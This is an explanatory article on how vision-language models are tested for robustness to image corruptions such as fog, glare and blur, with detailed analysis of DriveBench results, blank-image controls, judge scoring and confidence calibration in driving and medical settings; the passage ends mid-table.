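# Corruption robustness of multimodal models in driving and medical imaging

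## What is a corruption test, and what can its score mean?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. GPT-4o and Gemini are general-purpose VLMs, while Google's MedGemma is trained for medicine. Researchers would like to use VLMs in cars, to explain what the vehicle is about to do and why, and in hospitals, to answer doctors' questions about scans. The usual test is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about an image and the tester compares its answer with the correct one.

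In a typical driving question, the model sees the view from a car's front camera and must give the "moving status" (going ahead, turning left or turning right) of another vehicle, identified by its position in the picture. In a typical medical question, it sees a chest X-ray and must say whether there is fluid around the left lung. Most VQA tests use sharp photographs and well-exposed X-rays, but in real use there is fog on the road, lenses get dirty and patients move during scans.

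A corruption test measures how a model's answers change as its input images get worse. A corruption is a degradation that nobody designed to fool the model, such as fog, noise, blur, a dead camera or the streaks a metal implant leaves across a CT scan. In an adversarial attack, by contrast, an attacker searches for the small change to the image that most harms a particular model's performance.

### Building the test

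The tester starts with clean images, questions about them, and the correct answers. Software then applies a corruption function, which degrades each image, and leaves the questions unchanged. The model answers the questions again with the degraded images, and the tester computes a score for each type of corruption at each severity level. Severity is the strength of the corruption, usually on a scale from one to five.

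One such function adds fog to an image. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) computes each pixel's new brightness as J·t + B·(1 − t), where J is the original brightness, B is the brightness of the fog, and t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. That fraction is e^(−3.912·z/V), where z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. For a car 14 metres away, t is about 37% at a visibility of 55 metres and about 0.1% at 7.8 metres, where the car's pixels show almost only fog.

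*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for corruption tests with ImageNet-C. This test applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for networks that name the object in a picture. Corruption tests for VLMs have largely kept this format.

Severity levels have no common unit. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a medical test, tuned each corruption until the degraded image reached a set structural similarity to the original (1 means identical), from 0.90 to 0.98 for level one and from 0.50 to 0.59 for level five. Other tests use settings that look progressively worse to a person, but an image that looks worse isn't necessarily harder for a model. In *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), the mildest setting of "glass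 blur", which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points across nine open vision-language models, while the strongest darkening lowered it by 1.6.

### The accuracy drop

The main result of a corruption test is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on corrupted ones. A large drop is fairly easy to interpret because only the image changed, so the answers must have depended on something in it.

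A small drop is the difficult case. Perhaps the model copes well with fog. Or perhaps it hardly used the picture in the first place and answered from a language prior, a tendency to give whatever answer the wording or the training data makes likely, whatever the image shows. If most of the X-rays in a test show no fluid, a model that always answers "no" will keep its score through any amount of blur. What testers hope to find is visual grounding, meaning that the answer depends on the relevant content of the image. (Some papers, *MedFM-Robust* among them, use "visual grounding" for drawing a box around an object, a separate task better called localization.)

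In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) encountered this ambiguity when they tested two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Accuracy fell by only about 3% when they deleted a random 75% of the image tokens, the pieces into which a VLM divides a picture. They suggest that the remaining tokens may repeat what the lost ones held, that a coarse impression of the scene may be enough for these questions, or that the models may infer the answer from regularities in language.

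A model can also score well because the corruption was too weak to matter. Fauzan and Surya tested five small open VLMs of 2 to 5 billion parameters on naming an object inside a red box. Accuracy stayed within 5 points of its clean value at all five ImageNet-C fog levels, so a test limited to those levels would have made the models look robust to fog. By their estimate, those levels correspond to visibilities of 110 down to 55 metres, and the models lost half of their advantage over guessing only at 12 to 16 metres. In thicker fog, accuracy fell to chance.

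### Controls

The most direct control is the blank-image test, in which researchers ask the same questions with no image, or with an empty one, and measure how much accuracy remains. Any remaining accuracy came from the text. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it, so those questions required the picture. The models that Lan and colleagues tested also fell to near chance without an image, so language alone cannot explain their small drops under corruption. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found a much narrower gap for several driving models in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*. Medical researchers have run the same test with scans.

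When shown a blank image, a model may refuse to answer or give output that the scoring program cannot read. If the tester counts those outputs as errors, the model's score on blank images falls and it looks more dependent on the image than it is. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026), VLMs chose driving actions from simulated frames. One model gave unusable output on 54 of 144 blank frames and on 1 of 144 real ones. Its usable answers showed no sign that it depended on the image, although the difference in unusable output looked like strong evidence that it did.

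In an image-swap test, the tester replaces the picture with a different one and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Unlike a blank input, the new picture is an ordinary image, but it calls for a different answer. Lan and colleagues replaced the object each question asked about with an unrelated one and kept the question, so the right answer was always "no". Six open models still answered "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. With the original pictures, these two models had answered "yes" in 93% and 97% of cases, so their answers did respond to the image, but far less than they should have.

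A different answer after a swap is evidence only if the model gives stable answers to the same image. De Curtò and colleagues therefore sent every frame twice. One model repeated its answer on only 21% of frames, so a change in its answer after a swap can't be attributed to the swap.

A model's score also needs to be compared with the score of a constant answer. Testers often compare a model with random guessing, which gets 25% on a question with four options, but that baseline is too low when one option is usually right. In DriveLM, the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built their test, about 78.6% of the answers about the car's own next movement were "going straight". A program that always gave that answer would score well, so they rebalanced the questions. A constant policy can also score well when the model controls a vehicle. In the simulator that de Curtò and colleagues used, a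 policy of always slowing down, with no camera input, covered 514 metres on average and crashed in 3.1% of runs. A scripted controller with access to the true positions of the other cars covered 444 metres and crashed in 37.5%, though they acknowledge that the script was weak.

Testing people on the same images shows whether the information needed to answer is still there, which testing the model alone cannot show. If people can read a foggy picture and the model cannot, the problem is in the model. If people fail too but the model's score holds steady, that score is suspect. *SwordBench* (2026) omits the fifth severity level of ImageNet-C because the target object is often no longer visible there.

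Human scores also depend on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 960 questions about uncorrupted images under controlled viewing conditions. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 VLMs tested, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second. Kang and colleagues recommend the second procedure as the standard, which seems right, since a VLM also has the question when it processes the image. The 81.0% is still not an upper limit on human ability, because participants could not zoom in. A comparison under fog would also require showing people and models the same degraded images at a comparable resolution.

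### A worked example

Suppose two models take the same driving test, with invented scores:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Blank | Accuracy drop | Gain from the image | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 62% | 40% | 18 points | 40 points | 55% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points | undefined |

By the accuracy drop, B is perfectly robust and A is fragile. The blank column changes the picture. The gain from the image is clean accuracy minus blank accuracy, 80 − 40 = 40 points for A and 60 − 60 = 0 for B. The share of that gain which survives corruption is

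(corrupted − blank) / (clean − blank).

For A this is (62 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 22/40, or 55%. For B it is 0/0, which is undefined because B gained nothing from the image that corruption could take away. If "going ahead" is the right answer to 60% of the questions, B may just be giving that answer every time.

B could be answering a different 60% of the questions correctly in each condition, and only a comparison of individual answers or an image-swap test would reveal that. A's 55% is a ratio of scores, so it does not mean that A still reads 55% of the images.

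Saxena and colleagues use the same arithmetic to calculate the share lost instead. They divide the drop by the gain from the image, which they call "Visual Gain". For Model A, the share lost would be 45%. In their results, Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, gained 44.1 points from the images on MMBench, a test of general visual questions, and 10.8 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level exam questions. Averaged over 133 corrupted settings, it lost 6.4% of the gain on MMBench and 24.2% on MMMU-Pro. The drops in points are nearly the same, about 2.8 and 2.6, so on their own they hide the difference in the share lost.

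The ratio becomes unreliable as the gain from the images approaches zero. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images, and the average share lost to corruption was −6.8%, meaning that it scored higher on average with corrupted images. The improvement was half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions, and is probably noise.

### When the right answer is no answer

All of these scores depend on the assumption that every question still has an answer the model should give. That assumption fails at high severity. If an X-ray is so blurred that nobody could make out the edge of the lung, a radiologist would ask for another X-ray, and the model should abstain, which means declining to answer because the image does not support an answer.

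Ordinary accuracy counts abstention as an error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that under this rule guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. With four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average, while "I can't tell" scores zero. Suppose Model C scores 80% on clean images and declines to answer whenever the image is ruined or blank. Its accuracy drops by 80 points and the surviving share of its gain is zero, so both measures rank it worst of the three models, even though a car maker might well prefer it.

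Kalai and colleagues propose giving partial credit for abstaining and telling the model so in the question. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Replacing an abstention credit of t with a penalty of t/(1 − t) per wrong answer has the same effect, so a credit of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 points.

A test also needs to let the model decline to answer, and the wording of that option can affect how often the model chooses it. In Fauzan and Surya's experiment, Qwen3-VL-2B identified the object correctly only 38% of the time in fog with 7.8 metres of visibility. When given the extra option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", it chose that option for 85% of the questions. When the option read "I don't know", it chose it for 53%. Another small model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, chose the "too unclear"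 option for 96% of the clean images, even though it could usually name the object when it had to answer. If tested only on foggy images, that model would have seemed appropriately cautious. One way to prevent this mistake is to pair each answerable question with an unsolvable version and score the two together, as in earlier work described in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

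## What did DriveBench find when it degraded or removed camera images?

DriveBench tests whether vision-language models use the camera images when they answer questions about driving. Xie and colleagues released it in January 2025 and presented it at ICCV later that year. They tested 12 models in 17 settings: with clean images, with each of 15 corruptions, and with no image. Most scores barely changed when the images were corrupted. On one set of multiple-choice questions, half of the models did about as well with no image as with a clean one.

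### The images and questions

The images come from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars with six cameras each. The questions come from DriveLM, which adds questions and answers to those recordings. Xie and colleagues chose 200 moments, or keyframes. With six camera views per keyframe, each in one clean and 15 corrupted versions, that makes 200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200 images. The benchmark has 20,498 questions, but the main results rest on only 1,261 of them:

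| Task | Questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 400 | What is the moving status of this object? |
| Prediction | 61 | Which object should the car notice first at its next position? |
| Planning | 600 | What actions could the car take, and why? |
| Behavior | 200 | How fast is the car going, and where is it steering? |

Half of the perception questions are multiple choice with three options, and all of the behavior questions are multiple choice with four. The rest are open-ended. The other 19,237 questions ask about the corruption or mention it.

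The 15 corruptions fall into five groups:

- weather and lighting: brightness, darkness, snow, fog, rain
- objects on the lens: water splash, lens obstacle
- sensor failures: camera crash, lost frames, distorted color saturation
- motion: motion blur, zoom blur
- transmission errors: bit errors, a reduced color palette, heavy video compression

Software produces all the degraded images from clean ones. The fog, for example, is random noise blended over the picture, which is cruder than a formula that thickens the fog with distance. In the "text-only" setting, the model still gets images, but they are completely black.

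The 12 models are GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two models trained for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. All date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are for models well behind those of late 2026.

### Which questions stayed in

DriveLM's imbalance extends beyond the behavior questions, where about 78.6% of the answers are "going straight". DriveLM-Agent, which was trained on this dataset, could answer over 90% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly without any visual input. Xie and colleagues therefore resampled the data, but they deliberately kept the common answers the most frequent because they are also common on the road. "Going ahead" is still the right answer to half of the 200 multiple-choice perception questions, so a model that always gives it scores 50%, well above the 33% expected from random guessing.

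They also removed questions that had confused GPT-4o. In some, the only sign of a turn was a small indicator light, or the turn was visible only across several frames. In others, one vehicle hid another. In the January 2025 version of the paper, they write that they preferred questions GPT-4o could answer correctly, reasoning that a correct answer shows the image contains enough information. They kept some questions that GPT-4o failed, because people could answer them. In one, GPT-4o judged a pedestrian's direction by movement across the picture.

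Dropping questions that nobody could answer from a single clean image makes sense, but using GPT-4o, one of the tested models, as the filter may bias the results in two directions. GPT-4o answered some questions correctly by luck, and keeping those raises its clean score and would make a later drop look larger than it is. The filter also keeps questions that GPT-4o guessed correctly from the text. That would leave too many guessable questions in the test and raise scores without an image, for GPT-4o and for any model that guesses the same way. The filter can't have been very strict, since GPT-4o still gets only 59% of the multiple-choice perception questions right. Asking people to screen the frames would have avoided both problems.

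DriveBench's 200 keyframes come from DriveLM's training set, so DriveLM-Agent had probably been trained on them and their answers.

### The main scores

The main results are scores from 0 to 100 that another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave to each answer. This judge reads the answer, the reference answer and a scoring guide, but it does not see the image. Each cell below gives the score with clean images, the average over the 15 corruptions, and the score without an image, as Xie and colleagues report them for five of the models:

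| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 / 32.7 / 33.6 | 45.5 / 37.9 / 48.9 | 53.3 / 55.3 / 34.6 | 54.6 / 40.8 / 20.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 23.4 / 23.4 / 22.4 | 37.0 / 37.8 / 24.0 | 34.3 / 35.0 / 38.9 | 33.0 / 32.4 / 32.8 |
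| DriveLM-Agent | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |

GPT-4o had the most striking results, with perception scores of 35.37 on clean images, 35.25 on corrupted images and 36.48 with no images. Its planning score without images was about 97% of its score with clean ones. The corruptions did make the images harder to read, since people were less accurate on them.

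The paper describes the text-only scores as close to the clean ones across tasks and models. That description fits GPT-4o much better than the other models. Without an image, Qwen2-VL-72B's prediction score falls from 49.35 to 5.57, and the scores for Phi-3.5, Oryx and DriveLM-Agent fall almost as far. These figures are rough because there are only 61 prediction questions. For some smaller models, the main table also doesn't match the detailed results in the supplement. For example, the table lists a text-only perception score of 28.26 for Phi-3, identical to Phi-3.5's, while the detailed figures for Phi-3 average 21.5.

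### Accuracy without an image

The multiple-choice questions allow a more direct comparison, because the tester can simply count correct answers. These are the percentages for the 200 perception questions from the supplement by Xie and colleagues:

| Model | Clean | Fog | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
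| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Dolphins | 7.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 46.5 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 44.0 | 34.5 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 52.5 | 19.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.5 | 59.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 59.5 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 17.5 |

Without the image, six models stay within 2.5 points of their clean accuracy, and six others lose between 17 and 37 points. The test has 200 questions, so GPT-4o's half-point improvement comes from a single question. The standard error of an accuracy near 59% is about 3.5 points, so most of the small differences in the table are within sampling error.

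Several of the bottom six models score far below the 33% expected from random choice, so these scores don't establish that the bottom six use the image and the top six don't. Phi-3, which scored 17.5%, would very likely have done better by picking options at random. The scoring probably marked many replies wrong because they were refusals or text that matched none of the options. The supplement's plots of the models' answers leave out replies that match no option. A strong preference for one of the turning answers could also produce a low score.

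Qwen2-VL-72B's fall from 60.0% to 23.5% shows that it treats a black image differently from a photograph. If it was refusing to answer, that is what a driver would want, and GPT-4o's steady 59.5% is more worrying. The fall doesn't show that clean images raised Qwen2-VL-72B's score by 36.5 points. It was the best model in the test with clean images, but it scored only 10 points higher than always answering "Going ahead" would have.

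That small margin also limits what we can learn from the fog column, because a model that starts at 50 or 60% on these questions has little visual skill to lose. The problem is worse for the behavior questions, which have four options. GPT-4o gets 25.5% of them right with clean images and 24.0% without images, so it is at chance either way. Qwen2-VL-72B rises from 23.0% to 36.5% when the image is removed. A single frame contains little information about a car's speed for corruption to remove. DriveLM-Agent is the exception, at 44.0% with clean images and 25.5% without, but it may be recognizing frames from its training.

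### Guessing from the camera name and coordinates

Three models scored well above 50% without an image, which always answering "Going ahead" cannot explain. Something in the text must have helped them.

Models can probably guess answers without images because of how the questions identify objects. One question asks about the moving status of object c2 in CAM_BACK at (0.5443, 0.5639). The coordinates are fractions of the image's width and height, so the object is slightly right of the center in the rear camera's view. A car there is probably following in the same lane, so "Going ahead" is a good guess. A turn may be more likely for an object near the edge of a side camera's view. Xie and colleagues plotted the answers Qwen2-VL-7B gave without images against these positions and concluded that the model could use the camera name and coordinates to guess.

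LLaVA-1.5 didn't even do that. Both sizes of the model scored exactly 50.00% in all 17 settings because they answered "Going ahead" every time.

To remove the clue, Xie and colleagues repeated the perception test on Qwen2-VL-7B with a red box drawn around the object in place of the coordinates. When the image went black, the box disappeared with it:

| How the question marks the object | Clean | No image | Gain from the image |
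|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the text | 59.0% | 56.5% | 2.5 points |
| Red box in the image | 56.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 points |

Without coordinates or an image, the model defaults to answering "Going ahead" and gets exactly half of the questions right. Providing the coordinates without an image therefore raises its accuracy by about 6.5 points.

The DriveBench paper describes the results with boxes as largely unchanged across corruptions. But under snow, zoom blur, bit errors, a reduced color palette and lost frames, accuracy with boxes is between 48.5% and 49.5%, slightly below what always giving the same answer would score. With coordinates, it stays between 54.5% and 60.0% under these corruptions. The model seems to have gained a little from the clean image and lost that gain under these corruptions, and the coordinates seem to have hidden the loss. However, the gain is only 12 questions,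 so this is weak evidence at best.

A second variation supports the same conclusion. When Qwen2-VL-7B also received the two previous keyframes, its accuracy was 61.0% with clean images and 51.5% with black ones, so the gain from the images rose from 2.5 points to 9.5. Xie and colleagues stress that the text-only score is still high, but it is about what the constant answer scores. The model seems to have relied more on the images when they gave more evidence of movement.

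DriveBench also tested four models on BDD-OIA, a dataset in which the model chooses driving actions. Answers are scored by F1, which combines the share of chosen actions that are correct with the share of correct actions that the model chose. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 27.0 with clean images, 25.8 to 28.5 under five corruptions, and 17.6 with no image. The corruptions hardly hurt it, but it did use the image, which it had ignored in DriveBench's perception questions. Whether a model uses the image evidently depends a good deal on the question. Phi-3.5 fell from 29.1 with clean images to 15.7 in snow, almost exactly its score without an image.

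### Do the models notice the corruption?

Xie and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether models invent answers because they can't tell that the image is bad, or whether they can tell and answer anyway.

Xie and colleagues first named the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the objects "in the snowy day". Accuracy on the perception questions mostly fell. GPT-4o lost between 4 and 14 points on 14 of the 15 corruptions, and LLaVA-NeXT lost 19.6 points on average and 37 on water splash. Models now sometimes replied that "it is not possible to determine the moving status of the object". The researchers take this as evidence that the models are aware of the corruption and will admit it when prompted.

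The questions offer only "Going ahead", "Turn left" and "Turn right", so a refusal to answer counts as an error. The DriveBench conference poster reports that most of the models responded that they could not answer once the question named the corruption. If refusals explain the drop in accuracy, the models became more cautious, not worse at reading the image. Separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals would settle this, but the published table gives only the change in accuracy.

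Even if every lost point was a refusal, the model may have been reacting to the question and not to the image, since mentioning a camera fault could make it hesitate whatever the image looks like. GPT-4o lost 8.7 points when the question mentioned brightness, a corruption under which people still answered 80% of the questions correctly. Phi-3.5 lost similar amounts for brightness (9.8 points), fog (9.0) and snow (7.8), which would be odd if it was judging how bad each image was. Neither experiment includes the obvious control of naming a corruption while showing a clean image.

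Some results don't fit either explanation. Naming the corruption raised Phi-3's accuracy by 17.9 points for bit errors and 8.7 for darkness.

GPT-4 also rewrote the questions to mention the corruption and altered the answers where necessary. The new set had 5,475 perception questions, fewer than the 6,000 expected from 400 for each of 15 corruptions. The scores of the two LLaVA-1.5 models rose by identical amounts on several corruptions, including 1.04 points for darkness and 2.60 for water splash. Both models always answer "Going ahead", so the simplest explanation is that this answer is right slightly more often in the new set. Changes of two or three points in this experiment should therefore be ignored, but the larger drops are still meaningful.

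In the second experiment, Xie and colleagues asked the models which corruption the image had. This is better evidence of awareness because the question doesn't contain the answer. Oryx and Qwen2-VL-72B did best, at about 52% on average, and GPT-4o scored 40%. LLaVA-1.5-13B identified 80% of the motion blurs and 62% of the weather and lighting corruptions, but only 16% of the transmission errors. A model that often answered "motion blur" would also score well on motion blur, and the table doesn't give the rate of false alarms. Still, high scores in two groups suggest that LLaVA-1.5 can detect something of the image's condition, though it doesn't use that information when it is then asked about a car.

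It is apparently easy to make models better at recognizing the corruption. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, report on a 2025 competition with a driving track built on DriveBench. In the second phase, the winning team answered all of the corruption questions correctly, and the next two teams got 99%. The winner averaged 60.4% over all questions in that phase, so recognizing the corruption was not enough to answer the driving questions reliably.

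A corruption can also suggest an answer. Given a motion-blurred scene, GPT-4o answered that the car was "driving fast", and Xie and colleagues think the blur itself suggested speed. The answer matched the reference, and the judge gave it 100 points. If they are right, GPT-4o earned full marks by relying on the corruption rather than the content of the scene.

### How the judge hid invented answers

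The judge's scoring guide for multiple-choice questions gives 50 points for the right option and up to 50 for the explanation, including how well it describes the object and its surroundings. The judge isn't given the image and has to assess those descriptions from a short text about the object, so a fluent but made-up description can score about as well as one based on the image. In one example from Xie and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-72B answered "Going ahead" both with a clean image and with no image, explained its answer confidently each time, and scored 75 points for both.

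When black images replaced the camera images, InternVL2's accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions fell from 56.5% to 23.5%, but its judge score on the same questions rose from 46.60 to 52.46. At 50 points per right answer, correctness should have contributed an average of 28.25 points with clean images and 11.75 with black ones. The explanations would then have earned about 18 of their 50 points with clean images and 41 with black ones. Either the judge scored explanations of black images higher, or it gave points for correctness to replies that the accuracy count had marked wrong.

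People chose the right option for 93.3% of the questions with clean images, but the judge gave them only 47.67 because they wrote no explanations. GPT-4o scored 41.87 with 59% accuracy.

DriveBench gives 30 of the 100 points on open-ended perception questions for conciseness, clarity and grammar, which a model can earn without seeing an image. Two published examples show the same four models listing the important objects in two different scenes. The totals are 60, 60, 58 and 40 for both scenes, even though most of the answers for one scene included traffic signals and pedestrians that weren't visible in the images.

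Planning answers could score well even when their advice was wrong. In one question, a motorcycle was behind and to the left of the car, and the correct action was to keep going at the same speed. With the image, Qwen2-VL-72B mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign and recommended stopping. The judge gave this answer 43 points. With no image, the model guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and recommended slowing down or stopping, and the judge gave it 77 points.

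The judge gave lower scores when it had more information. It gave one GPT-4o answer 86 points when it had only the reference answer for comparison, 65 when it also saw the question, and 60 when it also had a description of the object. Even 60 seems too high, because the answer recommended slowing down or stopping, while the reference answer was again to keep going.

The older alternative is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording an answer shares with the reference. In planning, DriveLM-Agent scores 53.1 on it and GPT-4o scores 6.5, although the judge ranks GPT-4o higher. Xie and colleagues attribute most of DriveLM-Agent's advantage to having learned the dataset's answer template. With no image, it still scores 46.8. Faults in the reference answers also affect any such comparison. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a report on a driving model from Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University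 of Science and Technology, describes rewriting the answers in the model's driving question data to make their format and facts consistent.

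## Do newer driving models depend on the image?

Half of the models in DriveBench did about as well on its multiple-choice perception questions with black images as with clean ones, but those models date from 2023 and 2024. Studies published in 2026 tested newer models on other questions. Most of these models change their answers when the image changes, so DriveBench's result doesn't hold for driving questions in general. However, they are poor at judging how much they can see, and their confidence can stay high while their accuracy falls.

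### Glare, fog, blur and dirt on the lens

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with at most 10 billion parameters, because a car needs quick answers that take little computation. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general-purpose models. DriveFusionQA-4B specializes in driving questions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which can answer questions but mainly outputs the path a car should follow.

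The four corruptions are glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion, which consists of heavily blurred patches. For glare, the new brightness of each pixel is

min(255, I + 255·α·e^(−d²/2r²))

where I is the original brightness from 0 to 255, d is the distance from the center of the glare, r is the glare's radius (150 to 300 pixels) and α is its strength (1.0 to 1.5). At the strongest setting, every pixel within about 270 pixels of the center turns pure white, so whatever was there is gone. The fog is milder. It blends the picture with random haze and, like DriveBench's fog, ignores distance.

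Each image gets one random corruption strength, so results can't be compared across severity levels. This procedure follows the *Unstructured Scene Benchmark* (Zheng et al., 2026), which tests seven open models with six camera views and 20 kinds of degradation. Mammen and colleagues cite that benchmark and DriveBench as evidence that models still give plausible answers when the image is poor.

Their own results depend heavily on the questions. These are the accuracies for two of the four question sets:

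| Model | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, glare | NuScenes-QA-mini, clean | NuScenes-QA-mini, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 56.4% | 42.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% | 52.8% | 44.5% | 37.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 45.1% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4% | 50.9% | 35.3% | 36.4% |

DrivingVQA takes its questions from French driving theory tests. The largest drop across all five models and four corruptions was 2.2 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points. NuScenes-QA-mini has 1,117 questions that ask, for example, whether an object is present or how many there are. On these questions, Qwen3.5-9B lost 12.6 points under glare, far more than chance could explain.

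The difference could be explained if the models answer many theory questions from their knowledge of traffic rules, because counting the pedestrians in a scene requires the image. The corruptions may also have left the important parts of the DrivingVQA images readable. Mammen and colleagues don't report a blank-image test, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

DriveFusionQA-4B looks the most like the models that ignored the images in DriveBench. Every corruption raised its accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini, by 1 to 2.4 points. Alpamayo, also built for driving, lost 2.6 to 6.4 points, so specializing in driving doesn't by itself make a model ignore the image.

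The other two sets provide less evidence about robustness. On STRIDE-QA Bench, where models have to give distances and headings, the best model got only 18.1% right with clean images, so corruption could not lower its score much. Open Spatial Reasoning has just 50 questions, so each one is worth two percentage points.

### When confidence stops being useful

Wrong answers would be less dangerous if the model had low confidence in them, because the car could then ignore them. Mammen and colleagues measured the model's confidence in two main ways.

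Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin and takes a weighted average:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of zero means that, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

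AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. To calculate AUROC, Mammen and colleagues used an uncertainty score that also takes into account how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer.

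Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, both with clean images and in fog. With clean images, its confidence is 90% for each right answer and 10% for each wrong one, so AUROC is 100% and ECE is 10%. In fog, its confidence is 50% for every answer. Accuracy hasn't changed and ECE has improved to zero, but AUROC has fallen to 50%, so the car can no longer use confidence to decide which answers to ignore.

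DriveFusionQA-4B moved in this direction on NuScenes-QA-mini. Glare appeared to help on two measures, with accuracy rising by 1.1 points and ECE improving from 23.8% to 22.0%, but AUROC fell from 61.6% to 54.9%.

Qwen3.5-9B's ECE rose from 49.5% to 63.4% under glare, about as much as its accuracy fell. If the model was overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts its average confidence at about 92% with clean images and 93% under glare. The same calculation gives about 93% in both conditions for Gemma4-E4B. Both models answered only about three in ten questions correctly under glare, yet by this estimate their average confidence did not drop.

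On DrivingVQA, the models' confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones even with clean images, where AUROC was between 49% and 57%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had an even lower AUROC on clean images from STRIDE-QA Bench, at 34%, which means it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

### Can the software enhance the image?

Mammen and colleagues also tried Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), which requires no extra training. It uses the model's attention weights, which indicate which parts of the input the model is drawing on, to find and emphasize the relevant parts of the image.

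VEA recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points that Qwen3.5-9B had lost to glare on NuScenes-QA-mini. On DrivingVQA, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 6.7 to 7.8 points under the corruptions and by 7.4 points on clean images. The gain is useful but seems to have little to do with repairing the damage caused by the corruptions. Alpamayo's AUROC and ECE on the same questions got worse.

VEA lowered scores elsewhere, by 1.2 to 4.0 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B on NuScenes-QA-mini and by 1.3 to 4.1 points for Alpamayo on STRIDE-QA Bench. Mammen and colleagues explain Alpamayo's loss by saying that emphasizing parts of a picture adds no information about motion. VEA also takes time, usually less than a second but up to about three seconds on STRIDE-QA Bench, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres each second.

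### Adding weather to a clear scene

Another way to test whether a model uses the image is to change only the weather and see whether its driving advice changes. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) does this with clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a public collection of dashcam recordings, using a foggy, a rainy and a snowy version of each scene, 72 images in all. These images are called counterfactual because they show how the same scene would have looked in other weather. The full benchmark, which has a second part about junctions, contains 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions.

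They tested six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, most of them a generation older than the ones in the study by Mammen and colleagues. The last column below is calculated from the consistency that they report when they reworded a question without changing its meaning:

| Model | Accuracy on weather questions | Answers changed by new weather | Answers changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
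| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 13.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 27.9% | 12.9% |
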